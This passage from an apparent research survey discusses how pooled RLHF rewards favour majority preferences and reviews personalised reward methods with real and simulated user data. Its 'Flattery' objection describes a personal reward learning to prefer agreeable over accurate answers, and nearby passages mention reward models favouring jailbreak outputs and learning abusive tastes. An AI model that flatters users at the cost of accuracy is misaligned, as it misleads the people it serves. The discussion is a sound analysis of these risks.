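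They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, so that the optimal model gives each answer with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. For brief and detailed answers, this produces a 60 to 40 split regardless of the base model. The bonus alone made a small model, OPT-1.3B, write nonsense, so they restricted it to answers that the base model finds reasonably likely. On the HH data, the restricted version reduced the mismatch between the trained model's probabilities and the reward model's by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

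Those results concern pairs of exact texts. Xiao and colleagues found that the base model usually gave one text in a pair nearly all of the probability, perhaps because longer texts are less probable. A model can express the same view in many different texts, so this finding doesn't show that a viewpoint has disappeared. The experiment also used the reward model's preferences as its target, so it doesn't test whether people felt better represented.

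Best-of-N with the same reward model also amplifies the majority's preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues note more generally that any method that searches for the highest-scoring answer is searching for the Borda winner. If the base model is equally likely to give a brief or a detailed answer, best-of-N returns a brief one unless all $N$ draws are detailed. Best-of-4 therefore answers briefly 94% of the time, and best-of-6 does so 98.4% of the time, almost the same as RL with $\beta = 0.1$. If the base model answers briefly only 10% of the time, best-of-4 does so 34% of the time.

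Training toward an average rater results from the pooled reward, not from reinforcement learning, although both RL and best-of-N can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* offers control over reward strength, but this alone doesn't solve the problem, because turning down a pooled reward doesn't change whose preferences it represents. Users need separate rewards, such as one for conciseness, that they can weight themselves.

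A developer who trains one model for everyone also has to decide what counts as fair. In the example with brief and detailed answers, the main options give very different models:

| Aim | Brief answers | Users who get the kind they prefer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the pooled reward, β = 0.1 | 98% | 60% | 0.62 |
| Match the raters' votes | 60% | 52% | 1.16 |
| Help the worse-off group most | 83% | 57% | 0.83 |
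| Maximise total benefit | 0% | 40% | 2.00 |

Matching the votes gives fewer people the kind of answer they want than always answering briefly would, because each user gets a random kind of answer. Helping the worse-off group most still produces mainly brief answers, because the people who want brevity gain so little from each one that they need many to benefit as much as the other group. More comparisons cannot settle which aim is right. The last two aims also require knowing how much people gain, which their choices reveal only partly.

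### When people should share a standard

Pooling raters' judgements works well when they are all trying to judge the same thing. Ge and colleagues note that the usual fitting method comes from a tradition that treats people's judgements as noisy estimates of a common truth. If each rater has a 70% chance of picking the factually correct answer out of two, and their errors are independent, the majority of 15 raters is right 95% of the time. A separate reward for each user would lose this advantage and could teach the model to repeat that user's mistakes.

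A shared standard can also be desirable when people really disagree. A user who wants instructions for building a weapon shouldn't get a reward model that favours providing them. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise the Borda count for giving too little weight to strong preferences, but they add that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

But a shared safety standard doesn't require pooling safety judgements with other judgements, and their experiment suggests that pooling can weaken it. They used the HH data, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each kind of comparison separately and on both together. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one.

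| Training comparisons | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model preferred the harmful answer nearly seven times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness. But the harmlessness model was useless for judging helpfulness, so a developer needs both standards and a way to combine them.

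Their solution was a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. The range is wide when the training comparisons conflict, for example when an answer is helpful but harmful. Choosing answers by the low end of the range reduced the rate of harmful choices to 13.4%, while agreement with raters on helpfulness was 66.2%. The method doesn't require data on which instructions each rater followed. A developer with that data can train separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, keep the safety standard the same for everyone, and let preferences about length or tone vary between users.

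## What individual users lose, and whether personal training recovers it

Surveys of thousands of people show that users differ in the answers they want from a language model. The evidence that models can be trained to learn those differences is much weaker. Most of it comes from simulated users, and a 2026 test on real people's choices found no gain from fitting a reward to each person.

### Opinions before and after human feedback

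An early study, by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with American public opinion. The team took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and used log-probabilities to find how likely each model was to give each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of the whole sample and of 60 demographic groups. Their similarity score for a question with $n$ ordered options is

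$$1 - \frac{W}{n-1}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps along the scale that turns one set of answers into the other. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options, and a model always picks the first. Then $W = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1$, and the similarity is 0.67.

The table compares GPT-3's base model with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

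| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under \$30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of \$100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The RLHF model was less similar than the base model to every group. It was also closer to people on high incomes than to people on low incomes, the reverse of the base model. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, which fits the earlier finding that optimisation can turn a modest majority into near-certainty.

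Part of the drop comes from the score itself, which penalises certainty. In the example with four options, a model that picks at random scores 0.83, well above the model that always gives the most popular answer. The change in which groups scored highest is therefore better evidence than the drop that opinions shifted. OpenAI has not published who rated the answers for text-davinci-003, so the study can't trace the shift to particular raters. Survey answers are also a poor guide to what a user loses in an ordinary conversation.

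### What people prefer in conversation

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the instructions steered many conversations toward personal values or controversies. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

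No model suited a majority. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being the favourite when it appeared with three others picked at random, compared with 25% if all models were equally good. The 45% overstates how much tastes differ, though, because a model that everyone considers best on average will still write a worse answer to some prompts.

Prompts that several people happened to share give more direct evidence. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, and Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed when the prompt was the same. The researchers also asked all participants beforehand what mattered in a model. Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Their ratings varied widely on whether a model should share their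 values, with an average of 54.

When the team let 100 white Americans pick the model, Americans on average did at least as well as when a representative group of 100 picked it, but non-white Americans did worse. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed this.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more controlled survey of 15,000 people, drawn from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced and one was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B. Most prompts contrasted religious and traditional values with secular ones, or economic and physical security with self-expression. For example, one person who writes "I'm struggling with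 a loss" may want comfort that draws on faith, while another may want secular advice.

People in every country varied widely, but 21 models gave almost entirely secular and self-expressive answers in English. The models' range of scores covered only 41% of participants. The other 59% were not necessarily badly served. Preferences clustered around the balanced answers, and the researchers had selected the alternatives to differ in values, so the survey shows which answers people choose when they have options, not how much they lose by getting the default one.

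The models' uniformity also affects training. When a model wrote four independent answers, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Raters can't show a preference for a kind of answer they never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with PRISM's prompts, using GPT-4o to pick the answer that best matched a given value. They tried to teach two Llama models that value with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. With independently sampled answers, the trained models beat the originals only slightly more often than chance. When a single prompt asked for four answers with diverse values, win rates rose to about 70–90%. Some of RL fine-tuning's apparent failure may therefore come from the answers that developers ask people to compare.

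The team used this way of generating answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset separate from the survey, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. The median annotator supplied 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes the dataset better suited to testing personal rewards.

### Disagreement over values and over style

PRISM and the five-country survey both looked for disagreements over values. PRISM also asked its models to keep answers to about 50 words, which removed most differences in length. Features such as formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variation in its scores.

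The best evidence on ordinary requests comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024). *Diverging Preferences* studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed by more than a slight preference on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read a small sample of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

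| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

People seem to disagree about length on roughly 15% of MultiPref pairs and 11% of HelpSteer2 pairs, based on multiplying the figures for length by the overall rates of disagreement. The classification has no category for values, although some disagreements over refusals probably involve them. Style therefore seems to divide people more often than values do in everyday use, but no study here measured both kinds of disagreement on the same prompts.

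Personal training only works if each person's choices follow a pattern, and disagreement about a pair of answers doesn't show that they do. Someone who wants a long answer about tax law and a short one about necklaces will disagree with different people on each topic, and their choice on one won't predict their choice on the other.

### Inferring what kind of user someone is

Variational preference learning (VPL), from Poddar and colleagues, looks for such a pattern by treating the user's type as a hidden variable. A network called an encoder summarises a few of the user's past choices as a short list of numbers, $z$. The reward model scores an answer as $r(x, y, z)$, so the same answer can score differently for different people.

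A version with only two types shows the reasoning. Suppose half of all users prefer brief answers and half prefer detailed ones, and each user picks their preferred kind 80% of the time. After a new user has picked the brief answer three times in a row, the probability that they belong to the brief type is

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.520} \approx 98\%$$

VPL learns the types from data, and they can vary continuously. The encoder handles a new user without any further training.

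*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) compares VPL with its own method, PReF, on simulated users. VPL scored 78% after 5 choices from a new user and 80% after 10, but did no better after 20. PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85% after the same numbers of choices. The paper's text describes these scores as a measure of how well the reward separates preferred from rejected answers, while the table's caption calls them win rates.

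### Expressing each user as a mix of shared rewards

Shenfeld, who had also worked on value augmented sampling, designed PReF to find both the rewards to combine and the weight each user gives them. It assumes that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same few base rewards:

$$r_i(x,y) = \lambda_i^1 \phi^1(x,y) + \dots + \lambda_i^J \phi^J(x,y)$$

One network learns the base rewards $\phi$ from many people's comparisons. Only the weights $\lambda_i$ are specific to each user, so adding a new user requires estimating a few numbers instead of training a whole reward model.

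Suppose there are two base rewards, one for brevity and one for warmth, and a new user makes five choices. The table shows how much higher the chosen answer scored than the rejected one.

| Choice | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | +2 | −1 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 |

The user likes both qualities but twice gave up warmth for brevity. If $d_k$ is the pair of differences in row $k$, PReF finds the weights that maximise

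$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} \log \sigma(\lambda \cdot d_k) - \frac{b}{2}\,\|\lambda\|^2$$

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry fit, and the second penalises large weights. Without the penalty, the weights here would grow indefinitely, because positive weights with brevity above warmth explain all five choices, and doubling them always improves the fit. With $b = 1$, the solution is about 1.05 for brevity and 0.22 for warmth.

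Suppose the model can give a short, neutral answer (brevity 1, warmth 0) or a long, kind one (brevity 0, warmth 2). The personal rewards are 1.05 and 0.44, so the formula predicts that this user picks the short answer 65% of the time. A shared reward with weights of 0.3 for brevity and 0.9 for warmth would favor the long answer, scoring it 1.8 and the short one 0.3.

Five choices still leave a lot of doubt. The standard errors are roughly 0.7 for brevity and 0.8 for warmth, so the user might not care about warmth at all. PReF reduces this doubt by asking the most informative question next, which here would be a choice between two answers that differ mainly in warmth. In the experiments, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

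Shenfeld and colleagues first tested PReF on 84 simulated users, each with two fixed traits, such as a preference for concise answers. They report that PReF's win rate against the original model was more than 25% higher than a single shared reward's, and about 10% higher on PRISM's prompts. Five choices were enough for PReF to beat the shared reward. But a language model also supplied the preferences for the PRISM test, because people in the original data had not judged the same pairs.

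They also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices for training, then compared 15 default GPT-4o answers with personalised versions. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is the most encouraging result with real people, but it compares personalised answers with GPT-4o's defaults, not with answers chosen by a shared reward, so some of the improvement may have come from changes that nearly everyone would like.

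*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes each user's preferences with weights that people can read. GPT-4o proposes 20 features, such as humour, that distinguish the answers in a questionnaire. A small language model scores every answer on each feature, and a simple fit finds the user's weight for each one. Fitting the weights for eight users took 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while training a separate conventional reward model for each took 50 minutes on a GPU.

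With 50 choices per user, FaST's reward picked a simulated user's favourite out of four explanations 75% of the time, compared with 72% for the conventional personal reward models and 25% for guessing. Accuracy remained high with only 16 choices. The team did not test a reward model shared by all users, so these results don't show how much personalisation added.

Their results also bear on the complaint that training does worse than best-of-N. They used each personal reward both to choose among answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to fine-tune that model in several rounds on its best answers. Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.51 and best-of-N by 0.22 on a five-point scale for how well an answer suits the user. But fine-tuning had an advantage, because its first round could also use the answers that the simulated users had picked from the questionnaire. GPT-4o, a much stronger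 model, had written those answers.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, a 2026 paper, combines inference of hidden user types with weighted base rewards.

### Adjusting the mix while the model writes

A separate model for every user would be expensive, so personal rewards fit well with methods that steer a shared model as it writes. In value augmented sampling, for example, value functions for friendliness and conciseness combine as follows:

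$$\pi(y_t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)\; e^{\,s_1 V_{\mathrm{friendly}} + s_2 V_{\mathrm{concise}}}$$

The user can adjust the style between messages by changing the scales $s_1$ and $s_2$. Suppose the base model is equally likely to open with "Hey" or "Hello", and "Hey" has a friendliness value 0.8 higher. The model then opens with "Hey" 69% of the time when $s_1 = 1$, 92% when $s_1 = 3$, and 31% when $s_1 = -1$.

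Users can set the sliders without comparing answers, but somebody has to decide in advance which rewards to offer, and users have to know what they want. PReF can instead set the sliders from a user's choices. Shenfeld and colleagues used value augmented sampling to generate the answers in their PRISM test, so the 10% improvement over a shared reward came from personalisation at decoding time, though only with simulated preferences.

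Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, avoid a separate reward model. They first fine-tune a small adapter on each user's past writing, and then score each candidate token by

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{user}}(y_t) - \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t)$$

CoPe's score favours words to which the user's model gives a much higher probability than the general model does. As in proxy-tuning, the difference between the two models acts as the reward. CoPe needs an adapter for every user, and therefore access to the weights, so it doesn't help the customers of a closed model.

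### A test on real people's choices

PReF beat a shared reward in tests with simulated users who apply the same traits to every prompt. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same kind of model predicts real people's choices. They split each user's weights into a shared part, $\bar w$, and a personal part, $\delta_u$. If setting every $\delta_u$ to zero makes the predictions worse, the personal part contains useful information.

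The Community Alignment test used 200 English-speaking annotators with a median of 225 comparisons each. An existing reward model predicted 64% of the held-out choices. Refitting the shared part raised this to 67%, and the personal part changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Personalisation did not improve predictions even among the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each. In PRISM, with 1,029 people, a reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than one fitted to somebody else.

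New users did not benefit either. With five comparisons, the personal part lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points because it fitted noise, and with more data the difference shrank to zero.

To test whether the method could find personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users with opposed tastes. A shared reward predicted 52% of those users' choices, while personal rewards predicted 91%. When the team added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so there was enough data per person to detect a strong and consistent taste.

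The result is the most direct test of the third complaint, but it has limits. Every reward was a weighted sum of features from one 8-billion-parameter reward model. That model's developers had trained it to predict general preferences, so its features may leave out what distinguishes one person from another. A personal taste that applies only to certain topics would also be hard to detect. Too little variety among the answers could explain the result for PRISM, but less easily for Community Alignment, whose creators deliberately varied the answers.

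The test also weakens earlier evidence from LoRe, another method that mixes shared rewards. Its creators had reported higher accuracy, but they told Eldagla and colleagues that a bug in the released data processing had affected the figures. On corrected data, LoRe's accuracy in predicting choices was 3 percentage points lower than the original reward model's. LoRe had largely memorised its training data, scoring 99.5% on it and 61% on new comparisons.

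| Approach | Needed from each user | Gain over one shared reward | Users tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 5 to 20 choices | Not measured in the comparison with PReF | Simulated |
| PReF | 5 to 20 choices | Win rate about 10% to over 25% higher | Simulated |
| FaST | About 16 to 64 choices | Not measured | Simulated |
| Value augmented sampling with PReF | 5 to 20 choices | Win rate about 10% higher | Simulated |
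| Shared and personal weights, Eldagla and colleagues | Median of 225 choices in Community Alignment | None | Real |

### Prompts, memory and preset styles

A user can also tell the model what they want. Chat products such as ChatGPT remember details from earlier conversations and let people save standing instructions or choose a preset style. These features add text to the prompt, so they don't require preference comparisons or access to the weights.

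The simulated tests favour these simpler methods because their users' preferences are easy to describe. Thonet and colleagues built their eight question-answering users from three two-way settings, which were whether answers should be simple or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. A menu with three switches would describe each user completely, whereas FaST needed about 16 choices to infer the same information. Two selections from a menu would likewise describe any of PReF's 84 simulated users. Personal rewards should have the greatest advantage with people whose tastes are hard to put into words, but these tests include no such users.

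FaST's results show how well prompting can do. In one baseline, the small Llama model received the user's past choices, wrote a description of the user, and then answered. The table averages results over explanations and a fantasy role-playing task, as judged by a language model.

| Method | Win rate against the unpersonalised model |
|---|---|
| Prompt with past choices and a written description | 74.8% |
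| DPO on the user's choices | 75.3% |
| FaST with fine-tuning | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o given the user's true description | 94.9% |

Prompting came within about two percentage points of FaST without changing any weights. GPT-4o is much stronger than the 3-billion-parameter model the others used, so its result isn't a fair comparison of methods. But it suggests that a customer may get more from giving a clear description to a better model than from training a weaker one.

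PReF had a clearer lead over prompts. PRISM's participants had written instructions for how an AI model should behave, and answers based on these beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers did so 76.7% of the time with 5 choices and 80.2% with 10. However, the same language model made the choices that PReF learned from and judged the answers. PReF could therefore learn the judge's preferences directly, while the participants wrote their instructions without knowing about the judge.

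Older models followed descriptions of people less well. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as a member of a given group, most moved somewhat closer to that group's opinions, but the gaps between groups remained. The models they tested date from 2022 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

Stored memory resembles two baselines in CoPe's experiments. One, retrieval, adds relevant examples of the user's past writing to the prompt. The other also adds a profile of the user. The table shows how closely the generated text matched what the user had actually written, measured by ROUGE-L, a score for shared word sequences. "Shared training" means fine-tuning one model for the task on other people's writing.

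| Task | Plain model | Retrieval | Shared training | CoPe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.186 | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.239 |
| Reviews | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.146 |
| Topic writing | 0.105 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.120 |
| News headlines | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.179 | 0.184 |
| Paper titles | 0.324 | 0.347 | 0.456 | 0.461 |

CoPe scored highest on every task, but personalisation explains only part of its lead. For headlines and titles, training on other people's writing accounted for more than 90% of the improvement. For the three longer kinds of text, retrieval did at least as well as shared training, and CoPe improved on both. Bu and colleagues applied retrieval only to the plain model, so they didn't test whether combining it with shared training would match CoPe. The profile made little difference or lowered the score, which fell to 0.289 on titles. The 100 test users had the longest histories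 in the data, and a personal adapter would have much less to learn from for most people.

Descriptions and learned rewards can work together. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that adding user profiles to personalised reward models on Llama 3.1 8B improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject. VPL gained 4.4% on questions about art and 3.2% on questions about lifestyle. A developer could start with instructions and preset styles, then learn from comparisons only where users keep rejecting the results.

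### Objections to personalisation

**Flattery.** People may choose answers that agree with them, and a personal reward would learn this preference like any other. Suppose a user picks the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers in 9 of 12 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry weight for agreement is then $\log(9/3) \approx 1.1$. If the weight for accuracy is 0.8, an answer that is one point more agreeable and one point less accurate gets the higher reward.

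Users' stated preference for facts may be a weak safeguard. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between what participants called important in the survey and the reasons they later gave for their choices, although the design of the task might explain some of this. A firmer safeguard is to give accuracy the same weight for everyone and leave agreement out of the personal features. FaST makes that possible because its features have names, whereas PReF's base rewards need interpretation first.

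**Reinforcing existing views.** Santurkar and colleagues warn that models that adapt to a group's opinions could increase polarisation and create echo chambers. Thonet and colleagues add that someone could misuse personalisation to influence voters or sell deceptive products. A developer could respond by personalising only style. That would cover many of the disagreements in ordinary requests, but it would deny a religious user faith-based comfort they might want after a death. The developer could instead personalise values when the user asks for support or advice and apply a shared standard to factual and political questions, though the boundary would often be hard to draw.

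**Privacy.** A list of preferences can reveal a person's religion, politics or health. Training on the user's own device reduces the risk, and Thonet and colleagues chose to train one model per user partly for this reason. CoPe needs examples of text the user would not write, and it generates them to avoid using other people's data. PReF stores only a few numbers per person, but its base rewards depend on a dataset that records who made each choice. Written instructions have the advantage that users can read and delete them.

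Kirk and colleagues ask whether some preferences are illegitimate as feedback. A preference may conflict with the user's own interests, as when people want a model to seem human despite evidence of harm, or with the interests of others. They recommend being open about how people disagree before combining their preferences. They add that irreconcilable preferences matter less when a model adapts to one person than when it serves a whole group or culture. This supports giving users wide control over answers that affect only themselves.

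Answers that affect other people still need a shared safety standard, and someone has to choose it. This need grows as personalisation improves. One of FaST's simulated users was Grog, an aggressive half-orc barbarian who disliked most of the polite actions GPT-4o wrote for him. FaST learned his tastes anyway, and its answers beat the best of the available options 71% of the time. Thonet and colleagues present this as a benefit to people whom mainstream models serve badly, but the same method could learn a real user's taste for abusive answers.
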